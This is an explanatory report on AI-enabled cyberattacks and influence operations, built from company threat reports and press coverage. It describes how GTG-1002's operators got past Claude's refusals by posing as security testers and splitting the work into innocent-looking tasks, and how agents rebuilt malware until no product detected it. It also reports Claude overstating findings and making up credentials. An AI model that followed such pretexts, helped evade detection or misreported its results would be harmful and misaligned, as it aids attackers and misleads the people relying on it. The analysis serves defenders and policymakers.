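# AI in Cyberattacks and Political Manipulation: The Evidence and the Responses of Oversight Institutions

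## What are AI-enabled cyber and political threats, and who is placed to see them?

AI-enabled cyber and political threats are attacks on computer systems or public debate in which the attackers use artificial intelligence for some of the work. A cyber operation is an intrusion into computer systems to spy, steal, extort or disrupt. An influence operation is a deceptive effort to shape public opinion or political outcomes while hiding who is behind it. Both kinds of operation are much older than today's AI models. The people who run them include intelligence officers, criminals, activists, state media staff and employees of advertising firms that sell covert manipulation.

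Most of the AI used in these threats consists of large language models, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini, which write text and computer code on request. An operator can use such a model as a chatbot, asking questions and reading the answers, or as an AI agent, which uses software tools to carry out a task over many steps with little human input. A chatbot can explain to a hacker how to scan a network, while an agent can run the scan, read the results and act on them. Other models generate pictures, voices and video, including deepfakes, which are AI-made or AI-altered audio, images or video that show a person saying or doing something they did not. Some models are open-weight, meaning that anyone can download the files and run them where the developer cannot monitor their use.

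### Where the two families meet

The best-documented case of hacking combined with political manipulation predates all of these products. In 2016 the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency, stole emails from Hillary Clinton's presidential campaign and published them. *Phase-based Tactical Analysis of Online Operations* (Nimmo and Hutchins, 2023) reconstructs the operation, largely from US Justice Department records. GRU officers looked up their victims on social media, tricked them into giving away passwords, entered the campaign's servers and installed software that logged keystrokes and took screenshots. The operation's staff then released the stolen files day by day on a website called DCLeaks, sent material to unwitting people through fake personas, and passed some of it through an outside organisation. An investigator would have had to study both the hacking and the publicity to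 see the whole operation.

Hackers can also take over people's accounts and use them for propaganda. The operators of Ghostwriter, an espionage and influence operation that Nimmo and Hutchins discuss, used hacked email accounts to get into social media accounts.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a French-speaking hacker, labeled GTG-50029, who worked alone and used Claude in the spring of 2026 against European political parties, news media, think tanks and their software suppliers. Anthropic tracked 42 targets and found that the hacker broke into at least 14. The hacker took about 140,000 records from one campaign-management platform, including records of people's political opinions. The hacker then built a dark-web search engine where visitors could look up people affiliated with the targeted political movement by name.

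Leaks can target authoritarian governments too. In September 2026, days before Russia's parliamentary vote, a group calling itself CikLeak said it had broken into the systems of the country's Central Election Commission and wanted to expose how officials could manipulate results. Antoniuk (2026) reported in *Hackers claim breach of Russian election systems days before parliamentary vote* that the investigative outlet Important Stories had authenticated the leaked documents, but outsiders could not tell how much access the hackers had gained or whether they had reached the systems that count ballots.

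### The stages of an intrusion

Security specialists describe an intrusion as a chain of stages, often called a kill chain. The attacker has to complete the stages to reach the goal, so a defender who blocks one can prevent those that follow. Published versions divide the chain into different numbers of stages, but four cover most of it.

1. **Reconnaissance.** The attacker finds out what systems the target runs, who works there and what stands exposed to the internet.
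2. **Entry.** The attacker gets in, often with a stolen password, a deceptive message (phishing) or a software flaw. A flaw that the software's maker does not yet know about, and so has not fixed, is a zero-day.
3. **Movement through the network.** The first machine is rarely the valuable one. The attacker collects more passwords, reaches more important systems and leaves a hidden way back in.
4. **Theft or damage.** The attacker copies data, demands a ransom or disrupts a service.

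GTG-50029 went through all four. The hacker searched public software packages for access keys that their owners had left exposed. The hacker got in through a previously undocumented flaw in WordPress, the website software, which made it possible to create an administrator account without valid credentials. Claude helped develop and debug the code that exploited this flaw. To keep access, the hacker hid a small control program among a site's font files and tampered with one victim's backups, so that restoring them would bring the infection back. The hacker took between 12 and 26 gigabytes of databases from the victims' systems.

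Anthropic writes that none of the operations in its report depended on an entirely novel technique, but that the cost of the labour has changed. The extra speed, scale or skill an actor gains from AI is usually called uplift. It is hard to measure because it depends on what the actor could have done without AI.

### The stages of an influence campaign

In *Toward an Information Operations Kill Chain* (2019), the security writer Bruce Schneier proposed treating influence campaigns the same way, since they also proceed in steps and listing the steps shows where to defend. Four stages are again enough here: planning, production, distribution and amplification.

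A network that Anthropic traced to LKM Company, a digital advertising agency in France, shows how planning, production, distribution and amplification fit together. In mid-2025, while planning, the operators registered web addresses for about 70 invented news sites within ten weeks. They used Claude to write articles and to rewrite real journalists' stories with a political slant, sometimes slanting one story in opposite directions for different audiences. They produced at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages. They distributed these through the sites and some 70 matching accounts on X, and used more than 250 other X accounts to amplify them by posting comments. This is an example of coordinated inauthentic behaviour, in which fake or controlled accounts act together while posing as independent people.

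Hardly any real people seem to have noticed the campaign. Anthropic put it in Category Two of the Breakout Scale, a six-category measure of how far an influence operation has spread beyond its own accounts. Anthropic could not identify the paying customers.

Nimmo and Hutchins went further than Schneier and drew up a single chain of ten phases for both families of threat, based on the work of the threat intelligence teams at Meta, the owner of Facebook. Most kill chains start with reconnaissance, but theirs starts earlier, with acquiring assets (email addresses, servers, accounts, even offices) and disguising them, because a spy needs an account before looking anyone up on social media. The remaining phases are gathering information, planning, testing defences, evading detection, posting at random, posting to a chosen audience, breaking into accounts or machines, and surviving a takedown.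 Few operations use every phase. The early phases look much alike whether the aim is espionage or propaganda, which gives investigators from different fields a reason to share findings.

### Who sees which part

The stages happen in different places, and each place has a different owner.

| Observer | Sees best | Mostly misses | Can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI company | Preparation: requests for plans, text and code | What happens after release; work done on other models | Ban accounts, improve detection, warn others |
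| Social media platform | Distribution and amplification: accounts, posts, audiences | Who planned and paid; activity on other sites | Remove accounts and posts |
| Victim, and the security firm it hires | The break-in: malware, misused passwords, missing data | The attacker's other targets; how much AI helped | Close the hole, restore systems |
| Journalists and independent researchers | Public behaviour across many sites | Logins, payments and private messages, unless someone leaks them | Publish |
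| Intelligence services and police | Some of the actors: people, units, money | Operations they are not watching | Expose, support charges or sanctions |

AI companies are the newest of the groups placed to see these threats. OpenAI's *Influence and cyber operations* (2024) reports that operators mostly used AI models in the middle of an operation, after they had got their email addresses and accounts and before they released finished posts or malware. An AI company can therefore catch a campaign before it has an audience, but it cannot tell from its own records whether the campaign would have found one. Anthropic writes that its visibility ends once an operation is live, and that it then relies on open-source research, data from other companies and public reporting.

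Even the preparation is only partly visible to AI developers. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) describes a Chinese influence operator who used more than one company's AI model. GTG-50029 used stolen access keys, so its traffic appeared to come from the keys' legitimate owners. When an attacker runs an open-weight model on their own machine, the developer cannot see how it is used. Some of the work also involves no AI. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled "false front" operations* (October 2026) describes a Russian campaign built around a fake research centre in Latin America. Much of what the centre published was original research by local employees who apparently did not know who they worked for (Antoniuk, *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, 2026).

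Observers learn more when they combine their evidence. In August 2024 Microsoft exposed websites that it attributed to an Iranian operation, STORM-2035. OpenAI used that report to find ChatGPT accounts belonging to the same people, and saw that they were also writing posts for X and Instagram. Meta then confirmed that the operation's Instagram account was linked to a 2021 Iranian campaign aimed at Scotland. Nobody had publicly connected the two campaigns before, and none of the three companies had enough evidence to do so alone.

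Something similar may be happening with Politology, a Russian organisation that grew out of the Wagner Group's influence work. Anthropic linked it to a propaganda operation around a radio station in the Central African Republic, after a tip from the research project All Eyes on Wagner. Antoniuk reports that OpenAI saw evidence of links between Politology and the fake research centre but did not say who was responsible.

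That caution is typical of attribution, the judgement of who is responsible for an operation, which is usually given with a level of confidence. Investigators used to treat a sophisticated attack as a sign of a well-funded state, but Anthropic now says that, because of AI, sophistication no longer reliably shows who is behind an operation. Financial records and internal messages are better evidence, but outsiders rarely get them. The Russian influence operation Storm-1516 used fake news sites and manipulated videos in Germany's 2025 election campaign. Such evidence about it became public only because hackers published data in November 2026 from the devices of John Mark Dougan, the American in Russia widely regarded as its architect. The European Union had already sanctioned Dougan by then. Hock (2026), in *Hack Exposes Inner Workings of Russian Influence Operation "Storm-1516"*, found confirmation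 in the data that a Russian think tank with government ties had financed Dougan's work. The files also held proof-of-payment documents from an associate whom earlier press reports had placed in a GRU unit.

Much of the public record on AI misuse consists of threat reports, in which AI or security companies describe misuse they have found and stopped. Anthropic states that the cases it publishes are the most notable and novel it has identified and do not represent typical misuse. Threat reports are good evidence that a kind of misuse has happened, but poor evidence of how often it happens. A rising count of cases may mean more misuse, better detection or both. Some of the companies that publish these reports also sell protection, which may give them a reason to emphasize threats.

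Each observer sees only part of an operation and can disrupt only the parts within its reach. Sometimes action by one company is enough, at least for a while. After OpenAI blocked a network it called A2Z in June 2024, the social media accounts it had identified stopped posting throughout the election periods in the EU, Britain and France. Blocking was less effective against Doppelganger, a Russian operation that imitated European news sites. Nimmo and Hutchins recount that after Meta blocked the first batch of fake web addresses, the operators created hundreds more. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2025) therefore emphasises passing findings to hosting companies, platforms and researchers. But the companies say they do this "where appropriate", so much depends on their own judgement.

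The term "oversight institutions" covers public authorities, namely regulators, legislatures, courts, election bodies, and cybersecurity and intelligence agencies. It excludes AI companies and platforms, although they often see an operation first. Unlike companies, oversight institutions can impose sanctions, bring charges, compel disclosure or summon an ambassador, as the German government did over Storm-1516 in December 2025. But apart from the intelligence agencies, most of them learn of an operation only when someone else tells them.

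### From election fears to AI agents

Influence operations used AI before chatbots became widespread. In 2020 Russia's Internet Research Agency, the original "troll farm", used computer-generated faces for the invented staff of a news site, PeaceData. Worry grew sharply ahead of 2024, when more than 2 billion people in 50 countries were due to vote and anyone could produce fluent text, cloned voices and fake pictures at almost no cost.

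OpenAI began regular public threat reporting in February of that year and had disrupted more than 20 operations by October. Four networks had produced some election content, but only one, in Rwanda, dealt solely with elections. None went viral, and most of the posts drew few or no likes, shares or comments. The deceptive activity with the greatest social media reach in the October report was a hoax about the use of AI. These findings cover only operations that OpenAI caught on its own models, so they cannot rule out effects elsewhere, but they are evidence against the predictions of a flood.

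The early reports on cyberattacks also gave fairly little cause for alarm. Google's *AI risk and resilience* describes how state-linked groups from China, Russia, North Korea and Iran used Gemini in early 2025 to fix code and research software flaws, but had little success in gaining new offensive abilities. By October 2025 OpenAI had disrupted more than 40 networks, and its *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (Nimmo, Bumanglag and colleagues, 2025) still described attackers who "bolt AI onto old playbooks" to move faster.

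In November 2025 Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) reported malware in live operations that used AI to alter its behaviour while running. The same month Anthropic described GTG-1002, a suspected state-sponsored campaign in which AI agents carried out much of the attack. By September 2026 Anthropic was reporting that every class of actor it investigated had begun to work this way, and that AI executed or orchestrated the work in most of the cyber operations it described. People still chose the targets and decided what to do with whatever was stolen. In November 2026 Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) likewise described attackers moving to frameworks in which several agents work together. A companion post, Google's *Outpace automated cyber threats with security built for nonstop defense* (2026), announced that "the era of autonomous attacks has arrived", but it was also promoting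 a Google security product, so the case evidence deserves more weight than that claim.

Influence operations have changed less. Antoniuk reports that OpenAI's investigators said the two campaigns they exposed in October 2026 closely resembled complex operations from before the AI age, with some of the workflows made easier. Anthropic found operators who kept their instructions in permanent files, reused them across hundreds of sessions and ran software that sent Claude work in batches. This is closer to automated content production than to an agent that chooses its own next step.

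## What does AI do in a real cyberattack?

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) is one of the fullest public accounts of an attack by AI agents. It describes what the company's model did and what people did at each stage of GTG-1002, a campaign Anthropic attributes to a Chinese state-sponsored group.

### GTG-1002, stage by stage

The group targeted roughly 30 organisations in several countries, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. It used Claude Code, a version of Claude that can write and run programs, and connected it to ordinary, mostly open-source security-testing tools such as network scanners and password crackers. Most of the group's own programming was for a framework that split each attack into small tasks, assigned them to several copies of Claude, collected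 the results and started the next stage.

Anthropic trains Claude to refuse this kind of work. The operators got around that by posing as security-firm employees who were testing defences and by giving Claude small tasks that looked legitimate on their own. This worked long enough for them to launch the campaign, but the sustained activity eventually set off Anthropic's detection systems.

| Phase | What the agents did | What people did |
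|---|---|---|
| Choosing targets | Very little | Picked the organisations and deceived Claude about the purpose |
| Reconnaissance | Catalogued systems, services and login methods at several targets at once | Almost nothing |
| Finding a way in | Found flaws, wrote code to exploit them and checked that it worked | Reviewed the findings and approved the break-in |
| Moving through the network | Collected passwords and certificates and tested which systems they opened | Reviewed the credentials and authorised access to sensitive systems |
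| Taking data | Searched databases, extracted records and sorted them by intelligence value | Approved what to take |
| Writing it up | Recorded the systems, credentials and methods found so far | Apparently passed the access on to other teams |

In the first of two examples Anthropic gives, Claude scanned a target, found a flaw, wrote and tested an exploit (code that takes advantage of the flaw), broke in and began exploring the internal network. Claude worked for one to four hours, and the human operator spent two to ten minutes reading the findings and approving the attack. In the second, Claude logged in to a database with stolen credentials, picked out the most powerful accounts, created a hidden account for later use, downloaded the data and wrote a summary. Claude worked for two to six hours and the operator for five to twenty minutes.

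The report's best-known figure is that AI carried out 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work. Anthropic inferred this from the speed, volume and pattern of the requests. At the peak, Claude received thousands of requests at a sustained rate of several operations per second, too fast for a person to type or read. Claude also took in far more data than it wrote out, which suggests that it was processing stolen material rather than writing explanations for someone to read.

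These signs are good evidence that software was driving the work, but Anthropic did not publish a calculation that turns them into a percentage, so the figure is best read as an informed estimate. It is consistent with the two timed examples, in which the operator accounted for at most one-seventh of the time. The figure measures effort rather than importance, since an operator who spent two minutes approving a break-in still decided whether it happened.

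Anthropic confirmed only "a handful" of successful intrusions among about 30 targets, though it says these included major technology companies and government agencies. Claude's own errors were part of the problem. It frequently overstated its findings and sometimes made data up, reporting credentials that didn't work and presenting publicly available information as a critical discovery. The operators had to check every result, which Anthropic called an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

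Attackers have since begun to automate the checking. Anthropic's September 2026 report describes a Russian-speaking criminal, GTG-50020, whose system re-tested any access its agents reported. A group of Chinese-speaking hackers, GTG-10007, told their agents to supply evidence for each suspected flaw. Anthropic does not give error rates for either, so it isn't clear how much of the problem remains.

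MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' techniques, now has an entry for GTG-1002. Human hackers also use most of the techniques it lists, such as scanning, exploiting a public-facing application and reusing valid accounts. The entry repeats Anthropic's account, so it is not independent evidence, and nobody has publicly named the victims.

### Malware that agents rebuild

Unlike GTG-1002, which relied on standard tools, the Russian espionage operation GTG-20006 used AI to keep its own large toolkit working. Anthropic identified more than 20 targets across the group's planning, reconnaissance and live operations, including ministries, intelligence bodies, embassies, think tanks and defence companies. Most were in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. The figure is a count of targets, not break-ins, although CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report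 finds* says the campaign "hit" these organisations.

Much of the campaign began with phishing, which the group had largely automated. One set of AI workflows researched and registered web addresses and configured the servers behind them. Another sent the emails and tracked who fell for them. The main method abused a legitimate sign-in procedure for cloud email, in which a person approves access for another device. Victims who approved the request gave the attacker access to their accounts. The human operator intervened mainly to adjust the workflows' standing instructions.

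Other agents monitored whether security products had begun to recognise the group's malware. If a product flagged a program, the agents modified, rebuilt and retested it until nothing detected it. The new version then went to temporary servers, ready for use against the next victim.

This matters because much defensive software relies on signatures, which are descriptions of a malicious program's recognisable features. To produce one, a security company must obtain a sample of the program, analyse it, write a signature that does not block harmless software, and send it to customers' machines. Attackers used to need a programmer to rewrite the program so that it looked different. If agents can do that rewriting in the background, the attacker pays for little more than the computing, while the defender must repeat all the same work for each new version. GTG-20006 also designed some of its programs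 to freeze security updates, so a new signature might never reach the infected machine.

Anthropic says only that capable attackers can now outpace defenders in this way "at least in theory". It doesn't report how often the agents rebuilt the malware or how long each version went undetected. Rebuilding a program changes its appearance more than its behavior. The malware still has to contact its operator, read stored passwords or copy mail, and defenders can watch for those actions.

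Dekel and Fakterman (2026), of the security company Palo Alto Networks, report in *Recent Trends and Tactics of Agentic AI Attacks* that the agent-run campaigns they tracked used standard tools and left distinct traces, which is somewhat encouraging. But Italy's national incident response team found that each action by an agent can look like normal traffic when viewed alone, according to The Hacker News' *Switzerland Confirms AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Breached Critical Infrastructure Operators* (2026). Defenders have to look at where requests come from, how often they arrive, how much data moves and in what order. That is harder than matching a signature, and small organisations may not have anyone to do it.

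GTG-20006 copied mail from at least eight organisations, including a national prosecutor's office and a military education institute. It took more than 300,000 national identity records and registry data on over half a million companies from a North African government technology authority. It also exported the mailboxes of at least two makers of drone components, stole the development kit for a drone's vision system, and spent several days working out how the system was built. The group linked its own software to victims' WhatsApp accounts as if it were a second device, and switched off read receipts so the victims would not notice. The group's targets included at least two former senior Ukrainian officials.

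The group broke into at least three companies that run guest Wi-Fi for hotels and redirected guests' traffic to its own servers, where it tried to trick them into installing malware. Microsoft (2026) had been tracking the same method since early May 2026 and calls the campaign CaptiveCrunch. It attributes the campaign to a sub-group of Midnight Blizzard, which it has linked to Russia's Foreign Intelligence Service (Good Morning America, *Microsoft warns hackers are targeting hotel Wi-Fi networks*, 2026). Anthropic says its own attribution is consistent with public reporting that ties GTG-20006 to Midnight Blizzard. The attribution is stronger because two companies reached it from different evidence, but Anthropic published later and cites Microsoft's report, so their judgements may not be fully independent.

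### Theft and extortion at speed

Spies often want to stay in a network unnoticed for months, while extortionists can steal the data and leave. Anthropic used the label GTG-50014 for several operators it suspects are affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal group that steals data and threatens to publish it unless the victim pays.

Most of the intrusions started with exposed credentials. One French-speaking operator used ten rented cloud machines to download 1.8 million Android apps, take them apart and search the code for passwords and access keys that the developers had forgotten to remove. A second system collected keys from GitHub, a site where programmers store code. The operator's software checked which credentials worked and sorted them into more than 100 types. Criminals could search for exposed keys before AI, but a working key is only useful to someone who can navigate the system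 it opens, and every company's system is different.

The affiliates often left that part to AI. They gave Claude a general goal, such as using a credential or retrieving customer data, and let it examine the system, write scripts, run them and try again until it finished. Anthropic says the operators very often may not have understood the systems they were stealing from.

The break-ins were quick. One software company lost data in bulk within hours of the first access. In another case, the attackers started with a single stolen developer token, which works in place of a password, and had full control of the victim's cloud systems about three hours later. Defenders may not have read the first alert by then. Anthropic does not say how long the same people needed before they had AI.

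Suppliers were attractive targets because one break-in could reach many organisations. After breaching a company that provides software over the internet, an affiliate took data belonging to about 200 of its customers. The affiliate also collected more than 2,100 sets of login tokens from over 40 corporate networks in about 34 hours. AI agents did nearly all of this work. In another attack on a software supplier, the hacker took data from thousands of customer organisations. Claude seems to have played more of a supporting role in that attack. It helped the hacker understand the supplier's systems, create tokens with higher privileges and build tools for exporting data.

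The attackers stole more than a terabyte of data from a technology provider, including hundreds of thousands of national identifiers and millions of payment card records. They posted stolen material on a public website to press for a ransom. At an airline, they reached systems holding tens of millions of passenger records. They also claimed they could remotely control electric car chargers in the homes of an energy company's customers, but this claim deserves less trust because it comes only from the attackers.

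These criminals also remained careless despite using AI. The French-speaking operator left server addresses and passwords exposed and uploaded material to a public website from inside a victim's network.

GTG-50029, a hacktivist who attacked European political parties and news media, worked alone. The hacker built a framework in which a main agent managed several sub-agents. The sub-agents gathered information before and after each login, reviewed code for flaws and vetted the findings of different AI models. This work produced a WordPress exploit that succeeded against at least four websites. At one media outlet, the hacker planted a script that collected identifying details from the browsers of thousands of readers, and used it to look for the editors' login sessions.

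The stolen material included a mailbox of 15,000 messages, records of party donors and members, and student application files, some of them about minors. The dark-web search engine held tens of millions of rows, because the hacker had merged the new data with older leaks that contained health identifiers and information from the justice system. Matching names and numbers across so many inconsistent databases is tedious software engineering that coding models do well. Anthropic concludes that one person built the whole platform, so the hacktivist's case is perhaps the clearest example of uplift in the report.

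Both the hacktivist and the ShinyHunters affiliates ran their agents on other people's accounts. The hacktivist worked for a month entirely on stolen access keys. The affiliates used one victim's key for about three weeks to attack other organisations, including a French retail chain. A stolen key lets an attacker disguise the traffic and charge the computing to someone else, and it can be sold on criminal markets.

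### AI inside the malware

In all of these operations, the AI ran on the attackers' side. A few malicious programs instead connect to a model and query it from the victim's device. One example is PROMPTSPY, which targets Android phones.

A malicious app can stay open by pinning itself in the phone's list of recent apps. To do this, it must press the right places on the screen, but these differ between phone models, so a program with fixed coordinates often misses. The malware PROMPTSPY instead sends Google's Gemini a goal and a text description of the screen. Gemini returns an action, such as a tap or a swipe, and a position on the screen. The malware simulates that touch and can then send a description of the new screen to repeat the process.

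The security company ESET discovered PROMPTSPY in February 2026. Help Net Security's *PromptSpy* reports that the malware can also capture lock-screen data, take screenshots, record the screen as video and block attempts to remove it. Most of this needs no AI. For example, the malware prevents removal by placing an invisible layer over the "Uninstall" button, so the owner's taps have no effect.

Sources differ on how much AI matters to PROMPTSPY. CyberInsider reports that the malware uses AI only to stay on the phone. Google, which examined it in May 2026, thinks its developers had more in mind. A separate routine supplies the goal to the part of the program that communicates with Gemini, so the same mechanism could carry out other tasks on the phone. Google's interpretation is plausible, but the only use of AI that anyone has described is the pinning.

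There is also little evidence of victims. ESET's researcher worked from samples uploaded to VirusTotal, a site that checks files for malware, and Google found no apps containing PROMPTSPY in its official store. Relying on someone else's model is also a weakness, since the provider can cut off access. Google disabled the assets connected with PROMPTSPY, but the malware's developers had prepared for that and could send it a new access key without reinstalling it.

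Attackers also use AI to pad their malware with harmless code. Google found large amounts of it in CANFAIL and LONGSTREAM, two programs used against Ukrainian organisations, where its only purpose was probably to hide the harmful part. LONGSTREAM checked the computer's daylight saving setting 32 times. In CANFAIL, the AI model had left comments explaining that certain blocks were never used. The padding may confuse automated scanners, but any analyst who opened CANFAIL could see from the comments that the code was filler.

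### Finding unknown flaws

Similar untidiness led Google to the first zero-day exploit that it believes a criminal group developed with AI, a case it announced in May 2026. The exploit was a short program that bypassed two-factor authentication, the second check after a password, in a popular open-source tool for administering computer systems. The attacker still needed a valid username and password. Several well-known cybercriminals had planned to use the exploit against many targets at once.

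Google has high confidence that AI helped both to find the flaw and to write the exploit, partly because of the style of the code. The program had detailed help menus, a textbook layout and many tutorial-style explanatory notes, which criminals don't usually put in their tools. It also included a severity score for the flaw that the model had apparently invented.

The other reason is that the flaw was a contradiction in the program's logic. Its developer had made an exception for certain trusted requests, despite the rule that everyone must pass the second check. Traditional scanning tools look for crashes and for input that a program fails to clean up, not for contradictions like this. Noticing one requires understanding what the developer meant the code to do, which language models are fairly good at.

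The style is strong evidence that a model wrote the program, but weaker evidence that a model found the flaw, because a person could have found it and then asked a model for the code. The type of flaw makes AI discovery more likely, but human researchers find logical errors as well. Google does not believe that its own Gemini was involved, so it had no record of the conversation and had to infer AI's role from the program itself.

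The exploit may never have harmed anyone. Google says its discovery of the exploit may have prevented the attack, and SiliconANGLE's *Google says criminals used AI to build a working zero-day exploit* (2026) adds that the criminals' errors probably interfered with the exploit's use. The tool's maker has fixed the flaw.

Anthropic could observe GTG-10007 more directly because the group did its research on Claude. The operators were probably based in Changsha, China, and two of them were undergraduates. They set up a loop in which agents took apart the software of network and security devices, guessed where a flaw might be, wrote an exploit and tested it on a copy in the group's laboratory. If the exploit failed, the agents revised it. One workflow produced more than a dozen possible zero-days in a month, and the group did confirm several previously unknown flaws in a major security product.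 This makes it hard to doubt that attackers can find new flaws with AI, even if Google's inference about the criminals' exploit is wrong.

Attackers may rarely need to find new flaws. When a software maker publishes a patch, attackers can compare the old and new code to find the flaw it fixes, then target anyone who has not installed the patch. Riley (2026), in *Google says an AI framework turned security patches into exploits*, reports that Google thinks working from patches may be a more efficient use of language models than hunting for zero-days, because there is much less code to search.

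Defenders had little time to respond when two flaws in print management software from the Australian company PaperCut became public in August 2026. Criminals had already exploited both as zero-days. Within a day of the disclosure, security researchers used language models to produce working exploits. Four days after the disclosure, a separate campaign hit hundreds of organisations, and investigators believe the attackers also used AI to build their exploits. In one victim's network, they gained control of the central administrator account within minutes.

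### From assistant to unattended attack

At a low level of autonomy, a model helps a hacker write or debug malware, phishing pages or surveillance tools. The group GTG-20006 gave Claude more autonomy, letting it run commands and harvest credentials in victims' networks, but a person chose each target. The group also had scheduled jobs that renewed stolen login tokens and copied victims' cloud files with nobody present, so a single operation can involve several levels of autonomy.

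People approved each escalation in GTG-1002, but some of the 2026 operations dropped that step. Anthropic describes how a criminal, GTG-50020, ran an open-source testing platform against companies' live web applications and let its agents look for flaws and exploit them. GTG-50020 attacked about 30 AI companies in roughly four days, hoping to get access to an unreleased Claude model, but never got it. ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI* recounts a case from Google in which agents broke into a cloud system, then planned, built and carried out a mass theft of credentials in less than six hours.

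The most automated attack system disclosed so far is one that Google calls exploit_agent. Google disclosed it in November 2026, two months after saying that it had not seen a fully autonomous attack pipeline used against real targets. Otto (2026), in *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*, explains that the system automates the patch-comparison method. It continuously compares widely used software before and after each patch, infers the flaw, drafts an exploit and runs it. It uses several commercial models along with others that run on the attackers' own machines. Investigators found it on an exposed server, with victim data that pointed mainly to French media, entertainment and education websites. Comments in the code were in Russian, but Google did not name a group or state behind it.

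Otto reports that Google believes this was the first attack run from end to end by AI. In Information Age's *Google uncovers AI hacks with no human input* (2026), Google analyst Kelli Vanderlee described it slightly more narrowly, saying that the models automated finding the flaw, writing the exploit and using it to get in. The server also held scripts for exploring a network, guessing passwords and installing backdoors, one of which deleted the backdoors of rival hackers. It is less clear how far AI ran those later steps. But exploit_agent had clearly removed the human approval before a break-in, a step at which GTG-1002's operators had still spent a few minutes reading.

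Otto notes that tools running without supervision give up stealth for speed and leave conspicuous traces. That would be a serious drawback for a spy, but much less of one for a criminal who expects to leave within an hour.

Government agencies, which have no security product to sell, have begun to report similar attacks. Switzerland's cybersecurity agency confirmed five attacks with AI agents in November 2026. The Hacker News reports that four succeeded, two of them against operators of critical infrastructure, though without major disruption. The agency says the agents switch methods when defences respond. Italy's incident response team saw agents break into many systems within a few hours. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre found that the agents were exploiting familiar weaknesses, such as passwords left in published code and systems with no login check.

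In the cases that Anthropic investigated, people still chose the targets, reviewed the results and turned stolen data into money. For example, GTG-10007's agents surveyed foreign governments and ran 13 automated collectors on a schedule, but its operators limited their hands-on break-ins to victims inside China.

More autonomy does not necessarily mean more harm. Anthropic says that a person directed every step in several of the most serious compromises it found. A stolen database is worth the same whether an agent or a human copied it. But autonomy reduces the skilled work each attempt requires, which makes it worthwhile to attack organisations that once would not have justified a skilled hacker's time. Small and medium-sized companies were among the victims in Switzerland.

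## How much has AI increased the number and harm of cyberattacks?

More attackers may be using AI, and it may help them work faster or reach more targets. As a result, more organisations may be falling victim, and each attack may do more damage. There is good evidence that some attackers now work much faster with AI and use it for riskier things. Reported attacks have reached a record in Britain, but nobody has shown how much of that rise comes from AI. The evidence on whether AI has increased the damage from attacks is even weaker.

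### How many attackers use AI

Some of the most detailed figures come from Anthropic's *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026), which covers 832 accounts that the company banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. The researchers left out banned accounts that lacked enough detail to match their activity to techniques in the MITRE ATT&CK catalogue. They summarised each account's activity and found 482 different techniques in 13,873 observations.

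Most of these users wanted help preparing attacks. Of them, 560 (67.3 percent) used Claude to develop malware, and 64.7 percent used it to disguise files or code. Only 54 (6.5 percent) used it to move from machine to machine inside a victim's network.

The researchers also gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100, adding points for the threat the actor posed, the model's contribution, and the actual or possible damage. Between the first and second halves of the year, the share of accounts at medium risk or above rose from about 33 to 56 percent. Requests for help mapping the user accounts on a victim's systems became more common, while requests for help building tools became rarer. This fits a shift from preparing attacks to carrying them out, though Guru and colleagues say better detection may explain part of the rise. The score also doesn't measure whether attacks succeeded, since someone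 who built working malware but never used it would still get points.

Guru and colleagues conclude that the number of attackers using AI is growing, but they support this with shares of a selected sample, and a share can rise while the number of attackers using AI stays the same. The sample leaves out attackers whom Anthropic did not catch, those who left too little detail, and those who used only other models. The study also has no comparison group of attackers working without AI. It therefore can't show what proportion of hackers use AI, or even whether two-thirds of those who do are writing malware.

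The telecoms company Verizon used 11 months of the same data in its annual *Data Breach Investigations Report* (DBIR). The *2026 DBIR Executive Summary* (2026) reports that most of the malware attackers built with AI used well-known techniques. The median technique already appeared in 55 known malicious programs, and fewer than 2.5 percent of the observations involved techniques with one known example or none.

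Anthropic supplied the data for Verizon's analysis, so it isn't an independent check on the company. theCUBE Research notes that Verizon also takes part in Glasswing, Anthropic's project to study the hacking abilities of its most capable model before wider release. The DBIR warns that its assessment "might be obsolete by the time this report is finally published," according to TechTarget's *Verizon 2026 DBIR*.

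### Why threat reports give cases but not rates

Threat reports describe only selected cases, so they give neither the number of AI-assisted attacks nor the total number of attacks. Researchers would need both numbers to work out how common AI-assisted attacks are.

AI companies have a commercial interest in reporting dangerous misuse of their products, because the reports advertise how capable those products are. Combs's *AI has been misused for biological weapons research, surveillance and cyber attacks* describes accusations that AI companies are generating panic to show off their models. Companies can also have a reason not to report misuse, since admitting that criminals use their products may lose them customers or attract regulators.

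These problems were central to the dispute over GTG-1002, the Chinese espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025. In CyberScoop's *China's 'autonomous' AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*, the security researcher Kevin Beaumont complained that Anthropic's report contained no indicators of compromise. Other organisations can use these details, such as server addresses and file fingerprints, to check whether the same attackers have hit them. Beaumont added that the techniques were all off-the-shelf and that defenders could already detect them. *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks* (Murray, 2025) made similar points and noted the campaign's low success rate.

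Others questioned Anthropic's motives. The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts* quotes Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, who accused Anthropic of "scaring everyone with dubious studies" so that governments would regulate open-source models out of existence. Meta released open-weight models, so it had an interest in the argument too. The Stack also pointed to a better example of disclosure, a report that the security firm Volexity had published a month earlier on hackers who appeared to use language models. That report included indicators that others could check.

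Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team and co-wrote the 832-account study, told CyberScoop that the company had privately shared indicators with technology firms, research labs and others. He said that people had done the hardest part, building the framework that ran the attacks, and that without AI the campaign would have taken a team of about ten people.

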